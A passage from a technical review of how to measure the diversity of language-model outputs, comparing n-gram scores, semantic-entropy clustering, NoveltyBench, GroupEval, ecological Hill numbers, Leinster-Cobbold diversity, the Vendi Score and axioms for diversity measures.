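| Effective number of destinations | 1 | 5 |

The templated replies contain 10 different words out of 30. Each reply shares five of its six words, three of its five 2-grams and one of its four 3-grams with the others. The product of these fractions is 1/8, and its cube root, 0.50, is the self-BLEU. The Rome replies share no 2-grams, so their self-BLEU is 0. EAD changes nothing here because 30 words are too few for chance repeats, and gzip would also compress the templated replies more than the Rome replies. All four measures rank the model that gives one answer as more diverse than the model that gives five.

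### Tests on form and content

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, distinguished the diversity of form (how something is said) from the diversity of content (what is said). They tested diversity measures on sets of replies whose diversity they controlled, using three tasks: ending a short story, answering a Reddit comment and completing a three-word prompt.

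In one test, language models wrote sets of ten replies at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. In the other, crowdworkers wrote five replies that differed as much as possible in content and structure, then picked one and rephrased it five times. For each task, this gave 100 sets of differing replies, labeled as high in content diversity, and 100 sets of rephrasings, labeled as low. The table shows rank correlations with temperature and with the content label, in the order story, Reddit and prompt. Sentence-BERT is a network that produces the embeddings used here to compute the average similarity between replies.

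| Measure | Temperature test | Content test |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76, 0.89, 0.91 | 0.57, 0.34, 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65, 0.80, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.59, 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.69, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.63, 0.78 |

The human ratings of story endings are close to the maximum correlation of about 0.87, which a score without ties would reach if it separated the two content groups perfectly. Distinct-n tracks temperature better than human ratings do, but it tracks content much worse. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mainly changes form. Consistent with this, Karouzos and colleagues found that when they changed the sampling settings of base models, EAD fell by 18% on average, embedding diversity by 11%, and a measure based on logical relations between replies by 3%.

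The content test put distinct-n at a disadvantage by design, because the workers had to vary their wording even when they repeated their meaning. Models aren't normally given that instruction, and they often repeat words and meaning together. Tevet and Berant note that varying content without also varying form is almost impossible. The city template comes about as close as one can, and even there one word has to change. Distinct-n therefore carries some information about content in ordinary samples, but a researcher can't tell how much from the score alone.

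*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) ran a larger test with newer models. Three models had to write sets of four plausible sentences containing given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". The researchers made some sets less diverse by replacing sentences with paraphrases. They also made low-quality sets by asking for nonsense or by shuffling the nouns or all the words. GPT-4o rated the diversity of every set from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a measure as accurate when it agreed with GPT-4o on which of two sets was more diverse. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 80.6% of the time on a sample of 70 pairs.

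On sets that GPT-4-turbo wrote, self-BLEU on phrases of up to three words was right 48.4% of the time and distinct-4 was right 64.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best measure, a version of the Vendi Score (an effective number computed here from embeddings), was right 80.7% of the time.

Self-BLEU's overall accuracy was low because it was only 27.6% accurate on the low-quality sets. On the high-quality sets its accuracy was 73.5%, slightly above the 72.3% for average embedding distance. Shuffling the words of a sentence destroys its phrases, so self-BLEU rates the result as very diverse, but Zhang and colleagues had instructed GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diversity. Much of self-BLEU's error therefore comes from failing to detect nonsense, which matters for a model at high temperature but less for an assistant that writes fluent English. In a second task, explaining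 why a statement makes no sense, self-BLEU and the embedding measures were about equally accurate, at roughly 77%.

Distinct-4 has a different weakness in that it can stay high when sentences repeat the same meaning, because a paraphrase rarely repeats four words in a row. When Zhang and colleagues replaced two of the four sentences with further paraphrases of one that remained, distinct-4 only fell from 93.0 to 89.9 on a scale of 100.

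### Length and overlap between scores

Shaib and colleagues examined how much the scores overlap. Six models each summarized 500 news articles from each of two collections, so the scores measure repetition across summaries of different articles rather than across replies to one prompt. Compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with most of the other scores, including the distinct-n type. The exceptions were self-BLEU and a similarity score based on embeddings. Reporting distinct-n, type-token ratio and compression ratio together therefore largely repeats the same result.

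Length accounts for part of this agreement. Shaib and colleagues added up distinct-n for n from 1 to 4, which gives a maximum score of 4. The full articles from one collection averaged 452 words and scored 2.64, while their first three sentences averaged 76 words and scored 3.04. The journalists and topics were the same, so a model whose summaries scored 0.4 higher than another's might only have written shorter ones.

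Cutting every summary to the length of the shortest one for the same article changed how the models ranked by compression ratio. Before the cut, StableLM had the highest ratio, 2.72, and also the longest summaries. Afterwards Llama-2 had the highest, 2.96, and StableLM had 2.39. This method discards any repetition near the end of a text, and adding a model can mean recalculating the ratios for all the others, because the new model's summaries may be the shortest. *SPA* instead cuts every text to 100 words and drops shorter ones. Guo and colleagues draw 40,000 n-grams at random from each model's output. This is a form of rarefaction, which ecologists use to compare samples at equal size.

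The length problem affects claims about mode collapse because post-training often makes replies longer. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), models' explanations of their answers were longer after instruction tuning for every model and benchmark. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) points out that n-gram ratios fall as replies get longer, even when the content stays diverse. Without a correction for length, distinct-n would therefore show a loss of diversity even if training only lengthened the replies.

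The bias can also affect training. In *Diverse, not Short* (2025), Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues reimplemented a method that selects high-entropy stories as the preferred examples for preference optimization. The selected stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones, so a model trained on them would learn to write shorter stories as well as more varied ones. When they required the stories in each pair to be within five words of each other in length, the average gap was about one word. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for diversity can also shorten stories, and adds a length penalty to the reward to prevent this.

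### What exact matching is good for

These measures are worth keeping when length is controlled. Distinct-n and compression take little computing time, and anyone who uses the same text and software settings gets the same number without having to choose an embedding network. Self-BLEU is slow for large collections because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts. Shaib and colleagues estimated that self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions.

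Exact matching also picks up habits of phrasing that readers notice but embeddings can miss, because embeddings are built to ignore wording. In Shaib and colleagues' data, a compression ratio computed on parts of speech showed the most differences between human and model summaries, while their embedding-based score showed none. To compute this ratio, a program replaces each word with a label such as noun or verb before compressing the text, so that sentences built on the same pattern look alike.

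*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 recent models for verbatim repetition, using up to ten replies from each model to each of 112 everyday writing tasks. For each model and task, it measured the share of replies that began with the most common five-word opening. It then averaged these shares across tasks and rescaled the result so that 0 means no opening recurs and 100 means all replies to the same task begin with the same five words. The scores ranged from 24.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 91.2 for Mistral Large. Greetings such as "Hi Carol" explain little of this repetition, since Mistral Large still scored 90.0 without them. Differences between tasks account for 39% of the variation that models and tasks together explain.

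A measure of vocabulary would not have shown this, because a model can use a wide vocabulary within each reply and still begin nearly every reply the same way. Roongta and colleagues also computed MTLD, the average number of words a text runs before its type-token ratio drops below a set level. All 18 models scored higher than human writing in each of four domains, and Mistral Large was in the middle of the group. Part of the gap may exist because the human texts were short, but a gap remained in emails, where lengths were similar. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) likewise found about 249 different words in model texts averaging 466 words, against 131 in human texts averaging 273. The model texts have a higher type-token ratio despite being longer, so length bias can't explain the difference.

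Even the count of openings is conservative, because it treats "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" as different.

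## Deciding when two outputs count as the same

Counting output types requires a rule for when two outputs count as the same. Hill numbers don't provide this rule, because they are calculated from outputs already sorted into types.

### Lumping and splitting

Suppose a model suggests four birthday presents, each in five wordings, and all 20 texts are equally common. The effective number of types is 20 if each wording counts as a type and 4 if each present does.

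The chain rule for entropy connects the two figures. Let idea i have share pᵢ, and let Hᵢ be the entropy of the wordings within that idea. The share of a text is the share of its idea times the share of its wording within the idea. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

H(texts) = H(ideas) + Σ pᵢHᵢ.

In the example this is ln 20 = ln 4 + ln 5, and taking exponentials gives 20 = 4 × 5. At order 1, the effective number of texts is always the effective number of ideas times an average effective number of wordings per idea.

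If a model's outputs consist of 20 wordings of four ideas, and post-training leaves only one wording of each idea, an exact-match count falls by 80% while a count of ideas doesn't change. If post-training instead removes three ideas and leaves the fourth with 20 wordings, the exact-match count stays at 20 while the count of ideas falls by 75%. A coarser rule merges types, which never raises a Hill number of any order q ≥ 0.

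### Mutual entailment

One common rule, which comes from research on detecting errors, is to count two answers as the same if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) used this rule in *Semantic Uncertainty* because differences in wording interfered with measuring how uncertain a model is about an answer. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Merging the first two lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33, and the effective number from 2.57 to 1.38.

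Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the method further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their software takes the sampled answers one at a time and starts a group with the first. A language model compares each later answer with the first member of each existing group, and the two match if each entails the other. The comparison includes the question, so that "Paris" can count as a full statement. An answer that matches joins the group, and one that matches no group starts its own. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' shares, so its exponential is the Hill number of order 1 with meanings as types.

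Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, a randomly chosen correct answer had lower semantic entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over exact wordings. At least for factual questions, grouping answers by meaning therefore captures information about correctness that differences in wording obscure.

The rule tends to split answers that differ in detail. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when a television service launched, which drew the answers "1998" and "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software counted two meanings. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested 1,000 pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, and entailment models gave them an average similarity of only 0.29. General-purpose embeddings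 had the opposite fault, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer contradicted the other on the key fact.

On computer code, entailment models instead count too many outputs as the same. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Functional Entropy* that these models couldn't tell apart programs that did different things, and put most of them in one group.

The rule's accuracy also depends on how the outputs were sampled. When Kuhn and colleagues checked it by hand, it was right over 92% of the time at ordinary temperatures but only 61% at temperature 1.5, where many answers were nonsense. Grouping errors may therefore account for part of a measured difference in diversity between two temperatures, or between a base model and its tuned version.

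Mutual entailment works best for short answers. Two stories almost never entail each other, so nearly every story would count as its own type. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues first split the text into separate factual claims.

### Classifiers, judges and verifiers

The main alternatives differ in what they compare and how many comparisons they need.

| Rule | Input and procedure | Cost for n outputs | Characteristic error |
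|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Compare two strings | Almost none | Splits paraphrases |
| Mutual entailment | Test two answers to a question in both directions | Up to n(n − 1) tests | Splits answers that differ in detail |
| Trained classifier | Run a small model, trained on labelled pairs, on two outputs | Up to n(n − 1)/2 tests, plus the labelling | Unreliable on text unlike its training pairs |
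| Judge model | Prompt a general language model with two outputs or the whole list | One call per pair, or one in all | Varies with the judge and the prompt |
| Executable verifier | Run or check each output with a program and compare results | One run per output and test | Lumps different methods that give the same result |

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of answers. For part of *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) drew 100 answers per question, which makes 4,950 pairs per question. They used only a fifth of their largest dataset, partly because there were so many pairs to compare.

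A judge model can group all the outputs at once rather than comparing them in pairs. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives the judge a list of every answer and has it assign each one a group number. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) instead has a judge compare two outputs and treat them as equivalent unless the second would give a reader substantially new information, which is a looser standard than entailment.

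*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which judge models grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. The judges' main error was splitting long-winded refusals into separate groups, so ten refusals with different explanations could count as up to ten answers. This could matter for studies of alignment training, which often teaches models to refuse some requests.

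For some tasks, software can apply a rule for sameness exactly. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) counts two solutions to a maths problem as the same if their final answers are mathematically equal, whatever the reasoning. That rule can't detect whether a model has started using fewer solution methods. For code, a verifier can run two programs on the same test inputs and compare the results, but this counts programs as the same if they differ only on untested inputs. Bouchard and colleagues used a judge model for code because tests are not always available. When they compared its decisions with the results of running the programs, its precision was 93 to 97%.

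### NoveltyBench

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for open-ended prompts, where entailment works poorly. They counted two outputs as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as the same. They labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand, using 1,000 to train the classifier and 100 to test it.

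The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. The team wrote 100 of them, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, they drew ten outputs at temperature 1 from each of 20 models, most of them released in 2024. The score is the number of types in each sample of ten outputs, which is the sample's richness.

| Model | Types in ten outputs | Utility |
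|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Utility combines diversity with quality. A reward model rates each output from 1 to 10, but an output that repeats an earlier type counts as zero. Each later output gets 0.8 times the weight of the one before. The smallest Llama model produced the most types but had low utility, so much of its variety was probably poor text. Larger models in a family tended to produce fewer types, but the 405-billion-parameter Llama produced 3.20, compared with 2.49 for a 70-billion one. All 20 models had gone through post-training, so the table can't show its effect.

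Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 handwritten prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. Three models roughly matched the researchers' variety when asked, within one conversation, for a different answer each time.

The paper gives the classifier's accuracy on the 100 test pairs as 79% in the main text but 71% in an appendix. If the classifier were wrong at random on a fifth of all comparisons, ten repeats of a single answer would score about 2.0 types on average, and ten different answers about 5.5. The real errors can't follow this pattern, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smallest Llama score outside this range. Still, errors in both directions shrink the measured differences between models by making repetitive models look more diverse and diverse models less so.

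### Why the order of outputs can matter

If A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. A model that compares outputs in pairs may violate this transitivity, because the small differences it ignores in each comparison can add up. For example, a lenient rule might match "1998" with "October 1998", and "October 1998" with "1 October 1998", but not "1998" with "1 October 1998".

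Greedy clustering places outputs one at a time and never revises a placement, so its result then depends on the order of the outputs. Suppose it compares each new answer with the first member of each group, as Farquhar and colleagues do. If "October 1998" comes first, both other dates join it and there is one type, but if either of the others comes first, there are two. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged that their groups might depend on order, but noticed no problem in practice. Their answers were short, and borderline cases are probably more common among longer texts.

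Small changes in the grouping procedure can also change the number of types. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, used the NoveltyBench classifier but compared each output with every earlier one, so a single match was enough to join a group. The three dates then form two types in two of their six possible orders, compared with four when the software checks only the first member of each group. NoveltyBench itself compares each new output with a random member of each group, so the same list in the same order can give different counts.

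Scores from Xu and Zhang, who also drew 15 outputs instead of ten, are therefore not directly comparable with NoveltyBench's. Comparisons within their paper are still fair. They found that having a model reason in a language other than English but reply in English raised the number of types per 100 outputs by 5 to 8 on average.

Researchers who use greedy clustering could repeat it with the outputs in several random orders and report how much the number of groups varies. They could also have a judge sort all the outputs at once. This always gives an internally consistent set of groups, but the groups may still depend on the order of the outputs in the prompt.

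### GroupEval

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) took the second approach in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*. Diffusion language models fill in many tokens at once, and researchers usually evaluate them with scores computed on one text at a time. Amin and colleagues proved that such scores can't detect repetition across texts, because a generator with at most two distinct outputs can achieve any optimal trade-off between two such scores.

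In their GroupEval protocol, a judge model reads eight outputs from one generator in random order. It marks empty or corrupted text as invalid, rates quality and sorts the valid outputs into types, called modes. A new topic, purpose, genre or structure makes a new mode, but a paraphrase or a changed name within a template does not. Under this rule, the earlier holiday template with five cities would probably count as one type, whereas mutual entailment would give five. Someone choosing a holiday would prefer the count of five, though a reader tired of formulaic prose might prefer to treat them all as one type.

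The diversity score for a group of n outputs, V of them valid, is

GED = 10 × (V/n) × H/ln n,

where H is the entropy of the modes among the valid outputs. The factor V/n lowers the score for invalid text, so a generator can't gain diversity by producing gibberish.

| Eight outputs | GED | Effective number of modes among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All in one mode | 0 | 1 |
| Seven in one mode, one in another | 1.81 | 1.46 |
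| Four in each of two modes | 3.33 | 2 |
| Four different modes, four invalid texts | 3.33 | 4 |
| Eight different modes | 10 | 8 |

Two very different groups score 3.33, so it helps to report the share of invalid texts and the effective number of modes separately, as Amin and colleagues did for one comparison. They sampled the same model slightly more sharply, which favours likely tokens. With 16 generation steps, GED rose from 6.00 to 7.57 even though the entropy of the words within each text fell. The share of invalid texts dropped from 13.3% to 6.6% and the effective number of modes rose from 4.73 to 5.74, so both changes contributed to the higher GED.

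The modes are less reliable than the quality ratings. Amin and colleagues had three judge models score ten combinations of settings. The rank correlations between pairs of judges were 0.90 to 0.95 for quality but 0.48 to 0.90 for diversity. Nobody has yet checked the modes against human judgments.

### How microbiologists draw the line

Microbiologists face the same problem when they count bacteria from DNA. They often read a single gene, 16S rRNA, and group sequences that differ by less than a threshold, usually 3%. Each group, called an operational taxonomic unit, stands in for a species. In *The Dark Side of the Mushroom Spring Microbial Mat*, a 3% threshold reduced 30,861 distinct sequences to 317 units. *Benchmarking of 16S rRNA gene databases using known strain sequences* grouped 5,895 sequences from known strains. At a threshold of 3%, 23.9% of them did not form separate units, compared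 with 4.15% at 1%.

Schloss (2021), in *Amplicon Sequence Variants Artificially Split Bacterial Genomes into Separate Clusters*, measured both the splitting of one genome into several types and the merging of different species into one. A bacterium can carry several slightly different copies of the 16S rRNA gene, which is used to identify it. In one genome of *Staphylococcus aureus* and one of *Staphylococcus epidermidis*, each with five copies, all ten copies differed. Exact matching therefore gives ten types for these two species, while grouping sequences that differ by up to 3% gives one.

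A typical *E. coli* genome has seven copies of the 16S rRNA gene, in about five versions. Exact matching therefore counts one bacterium as five types, much as it counts one idea worded five ways as five different outputs. For species with seven copies, Schloss had to allow sequences in the same unit to differ by up to 5.25% to keep each genome in one unit 95% of the time. But at a threshold of 3%, 27.4% of the units already contained more than one species. Species with more copies also make a community look richer than it is.

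Microbiologists have not agreed on a solution. *Alignment and clustering of phylogenetic markers* found that the threshold affects measured diversity more than any other part of the grouping method, and that studies with different thresholds are hard or impossible to compare. *Considerations and best practices in animal science 16S ribosomal RNA gene sequencing* describes two ways to make results comparable. Researchers can match sequences to a fixed reference database, which loses any sequence the database lacks, or they can count exact variants after removing sequencing errors. Schloss rejects exact variants because he considers splitting one genome into several groups a worse error than merging different species into one.

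Researchers can match a language model's outputs to a fixed list of permitted answers, much as ecologists match samples to a reference database, but both methods handle unexpected cases poorly. Where no such list exists, researchers can classify the same outputs by a fine rule that distinguishes wordings and a coarse rule that distinguishes ideas. If each fine type belongs to only one coarse type, the chain rule separates changes in ideas from changes in wording.

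## Taking similarity between outputs into account

A grouping rule makes similarity all or nothing. If a model suggests a red scarf, a blue scarf and a telescope as birthday presents, the rule either puts the scarves in one group or treats them as no more alike than a scarf and a telescope. One can instead give each pair of outputs a similarity from 0 to 1 and compute diversity from the matrix of these similarities. For n outputs, the matrix is n × n, with 1s on the diagonal because every output is identical to itself. Leinster points out that microbiologists can also apply such measures directly to bacterial DNA, without grouping it first.

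The evaluator then chooses a similarity measure instead of a grouping rule, and also chooses among several ways to turn the similarity matrix into one number. The two best-known effective numbers can differ by a factor of two or more on the same matrix.

### Embedding dispersion and Rao's entropy

Embedding dispersion, the average distance between the outputs' embeddings, is the simplest of these numbers. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), for example, takes 50 replies from each model to each prompt and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of different replies. Estève and colleagues found other papers that average BLEU, token overlap or entailment scores in the same way.

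Ecologists call nearly the same quantity Rao's quadratic entropy, after the statistician C. R. Rao. For types with shares p and distances d,

Q = Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of types. Q is the expected distance between two randomly drawn outputs. If any two different types are at distance 1, it equals the Gini-Simpson index.

The formula can be applied to embeddings by treating each of the n outputs as a type with share 1/n. Q is then the average of all n² entries in the distance matrix, including the n zeros on the diagonal, where each output is compared with itself. Embedding dispersion leaves out these self-comparisons, so it equals Q × n/(n − 1), which is about 7% larger than Q for 16 outputs.

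With cosine distance and embeddings of length 1, Q depends only on the length of the average embedding m. The average cosine over all pairs, including each reply paired with itself, is |m|², so Q = 1 − |m|². Two samples can therefore have the same Q even if their replies are distributed very differently. For example, a model that alternates between two unrelated answers has a Q of 0.5. In a large sample, Q is also almost 0.5 for a model whose replies are all different but each have a similarity of 0.5 to all the others.

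### Leinster-Cobbold diversity

Leinster and his colleague Christina Cobbold extended the Hill numbers to similar species in 2012. Hill numbers average the rarities 1/p. Leinster and Cobbold replaced the share of a type by its ordinariness,

(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼpⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the similarity between types i and j. This is the expected similarity between type i and a randomly drawn output. A type is ordinary if it is common or if it resembles common types. The diversity of order q is

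D_q^Z = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)),

and at order 1 the limit is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln (Zp)ᵢ). If different types have a similarity of 0, then (Zp)ᵢ = pᵢ and the formula gives the ordinary Hill number.

At order 2 the exponent 1/(1−q) is −1, so the diversity is 1/Σ pᵢpⱼzᵢⱼ, the reciprocal of the average similarity. If similarity is 1 minus distance, then

Σ pᵢpⱼzᵢⱼ = Σ pᵢpⱼ − Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ = 1 − Q,

because the products of the shares add up to 1. The order-2 diversity is therefore 1/(1 − Q).

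The formula 1/(1 − Q) requires the average distance Q to include self-pairs, in which each output is compared with itself. For ten wholly dissimilar outputs, this gives a Q of 0.9 and a diversity of 10, as it should. If self-pairs are left out, the average distance is 1 and the formula is undefined because it divides by zero.

We can therefore convert published dispersions into effective numbers. Using 16 replies per prompt, Karouzos and colleagues reported dispersions for Olmo 3 stories of 0.54 before post-training and 0.20 after it. Multiplying these by 15/16 gives Q values of 0.506 and 0.188, which correspond to effective numbers of 2.03 and 1.23. Dispersion fell by 63%, but the effective number fell by 39%. The conversion is approximate because the published figures are averages over many prompts. It doesn't change the ranking of the two models, since 1/(1 − Q) rises whenever Q does.

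### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a different effective number, which machine-learning researchers now use widely. One computes it as follows:

1. Choose a similarity function k that gives 1 for identical outputs. It must be positive semidefinite, a technical condition that rules out negative eigenvalues in the steps below. Cosine similarity meets it.
2. Fill an n × n matrix K with the similarities between all pairs of outputs.
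3. Divide every entry by n, so that the diagonal adds up to 1.
4. Find the eigenvalues λ of K/n. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it does not change. These are never negative and add up to 1, so one can treat them like shares.
5. Take the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

With cosine similarity, each eigenvalue is the fraction of the embeddings' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular axes. The first axis points in the direction along which the embeddings have the most squared length, and each later axis does the same among the directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. The Vendi Score is thus an effective number of directions, and it can't exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding.

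In *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) extended the Vendi Score to other orders q by putting the eigenvalues into the Hill formula, (Σ λ^q)^(1/(1−q)). They proved that if the outputs fall into completely dissimilar types, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the types' shares of the outputs. The Vendi Score of each order is then the Hill number of that order.

The order-2 Vendi Score can be computed without eigenvalues, because the sum of λ² equals the average of the squared similarities, (1/n²) Σ kᵢⱼ². The score is the reciprocal of this average. Its logarithm is called the Rényi kernel entropy (RKE) and comes from computer vision. The corresponding Leinster-Cobbold number is the reciprocal of the average unsquared similarity. If no similarity is negative, the order-2 Vendi Score is at least as high as the Leinster-Cobbold number, because squaring a number from 0 to 1 never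 makes it larger.

### Why the two effective numbers disagree

The Leinster-Cobbold diversity and the Vendi Score differ for two outputs with a similarity of 0.8. Each output has a share of 0.5, so its ordinariness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and the Leinster-Cobbold diversity is 1/0.9 = 1.11. The Vendi Score is computed from the eigenvalues of K/2, where K is the similarity matrix. K/2 has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1. Their entropy is 0.325, and the Vendi Score is exp(0.325) = 1.38.

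| Order q | Leinster-Cobbold | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| ∞ | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The order q means something different in each column. In the Leinster-Cobbold diversity, it sets how much weight ordinary types get relative to unusual ones. These two outputs are equally ordinary, so q makes no difference. In the Vendi Score, q sets how much weight larger eigenvalues get relative to smaller ones. Here the eigenvalues are 0.9, for what the outputs have in common, and 0.1, for what separates them. A Vendi profile can therefore slope steeply even when all answers are equally common, so a steep slope is not evidence that some answers are more common than others. At order 0, the Vendi Score is 2 for any two outputs that differ at all.

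Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generated images because low orders respond to rare classes. For text, low orders would also give a lot of weight to small differences in wording if those differences affect the embedding.

Friedman and Dieng argue for the Vendi Score mainly because it accounts for how features are combined. Suppose every story has a nurse or a pilot as its hero and takes place in a desert or a port. Two stories have a similarity of 1 if they share both features, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. One model writes only about nurses in deserts and pilots in ports, half the time each. Another writes all four combinations equally often. Both models have an average similarity of 0.5 and a Leinster-Cobbold diversity of 2 at every order, but the Vendi Score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second. Someone who read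 many stories from each would probably also find the second model more diverse.

The Vendi Score can also seem too high. If every pair among n replies has a similarity of 0.8, the Leinster-Cobbold diversity approaches 1/0.8 = 1.25 as n increases. The Vendi Score keeps rising, from 1.38 for two replies to 2.69 for 16 and 4.09 for 100, because each new reply differs from all the others in its own way. Whether a hundred such replies count as about one idea or about four depends on the purpose. The Leinster-Cobbold number is better for finding out how different the next reply will be, and the Vendi Score is better for finding out how many independent ways the replies vary.

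The choice between Leinster-Cobbold diversity and the Vendi Score affects estimates of mode collapse. If the dispersion of 16 replies to one prompt falls from 0.54 to 0.20, as in the Olmo 3 averages, and every pair of replies is equally similar, the Leinster-Cobbold diversity falls by 39%, from 2.03 to 1.23. The Vendi Score of order 1 falls by 66%, from 7.88 to 2.69. Real replies would have the same or a lower Vendi Score, because equal similarity gives the highest score possible for a given average similarity.

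Cluster counts differ from both mean distance and the Vendi Score. *More Is Not More* (2026) uses all three to measure the variety of opinions in simulations with language models, with a similarity threshold of 0.65 for the clusters. It describes the Vendi Score as a smooth counterpart of the cluster count. As the similarity between two opinions falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the cluster count jumps from one to two, while the Vendi Score rises only from 1.38 to 1.65. But the scales of the two measures need not match. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) compared 73 websites that people had built with AI coding tools. The Vendi Score of order 2 was 12.0, while the Hill number of the same order was 6.0 when the sites were grouped into six archetypes and each leftover site was counted as its own type. Anyone who says the websites amount to "about twelve designs" would therefore need to name the measure.

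### Three axioms for diversity

Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Measuring Diversity*, approached the choice of measure through axioms, as Leinster did for Hill numbers. They assumed a fixed number of outputs with known distances and required three properties:

- Monotonicity: if some distances increase and none decreases, diversity rises.
- Uniqueness: replacing a duplicate with an output that matches none of the others raises diversity.
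- Continuity: small changes in the distances cause only small changes in diversity.

None of the existing measures they examined has all three.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leinster-Cobbold | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vendi Score, order 1 | No | No | Yes |
| RKE | Yes, if no similarity is negative | No | Yes |
| Fraction of distinct outputs | No | Yes | No |

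Average distance fails the uniqueness test. Mironov and Prokhorenkova placed 16 points in a square with sides of length 1, first in piles of four at the corners and then in an evenly spaced grid. The average distance between points is 0.91 for the piles and 0.71 for the grid. No arrangement of 16 points has a higher average distance than the piles, so training a model to maximize average distance would reward it for repeating a few extreme answers.

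Their counterexample for the Vendi Score uses cosine similarity and three points on a circle, at 0, 0.6 and 2.0 radians. Moving the third point 0.1 radians further from both others reduces the Vendi Score from 1.941 to 1.916. The first and third points were already more than a right angle apart, so the move brought them closer to being opposite. Opposite vectors lie on the same axis, and the eigenvalues depend only on how much length lies along each axis.

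The Vendi Score can also move in the wrong direction when no similarity is negative. In an invented example with three texts, the third has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the other two. If the similarity between the first two rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the score should fall, but it rises from 2.056 to 2.069. When the first two texts are far apart, the third is almost a blend of them and adds little. As they move closer together, the third becomes more distinct from any blend of the two. Pasarkar and Dieng list monotonicity among the axioms for diversity and write that the Vendi scores satisfy these axioms, but both examples contradict this. The errors are about 1% in each case, so they matter more for training a model on the score than for comparing two very different models.

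Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all three axioms. For each size k from 2 to n, MultiDimVolume finds the k outputs with the largest product of pairwise distances, then adds up these products. A group that contains two identical outputs has a product of zero, so duplicates add nothing to the total. IntegralMaxClique finds the largest group of outputs that are all at least t apart, adds up the distances within it, and integrates this sum over all t.

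Both are NP-hard to compute, so a fast general method for either would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that currently have none. It is not known whether any measure can satisfy the axioms and be practical to compute. With 16 replies per prompt, though, both are still feasible, because a computer can check all 65,536 subsets of the replies.

### Would ecologists accept the axioms?

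Ecologists would probably accept monotonicity, which Leinster-Cobbold diversity satisfies, and continuity resembles one of the conditions in Leinster's theorem. Uniqueness also seems acceptable. When types are wholly dissimilar, every Hill number of positive order satisfies it, because moving one output from a repeated type to a new type makes the shares more even.

The problem comes from combining uniqueness with continuity. Suppose a sample contains several different answers, and one further output has to duplicate either answer X or answer Y. If we place the output very close to X, but not exactly on it, it is unique, so by the uniqueness axiom the sample is more diverse than it would be with a second copy of Y. If we then move the output onto X, continuity means the score can't jump, so a second copy of X must score at least as high as a second copy of Y. Swapping X and Y in this argument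 shows that the two scores are equal. The score therefore doesn't depend on which answers the duplicates repeat.

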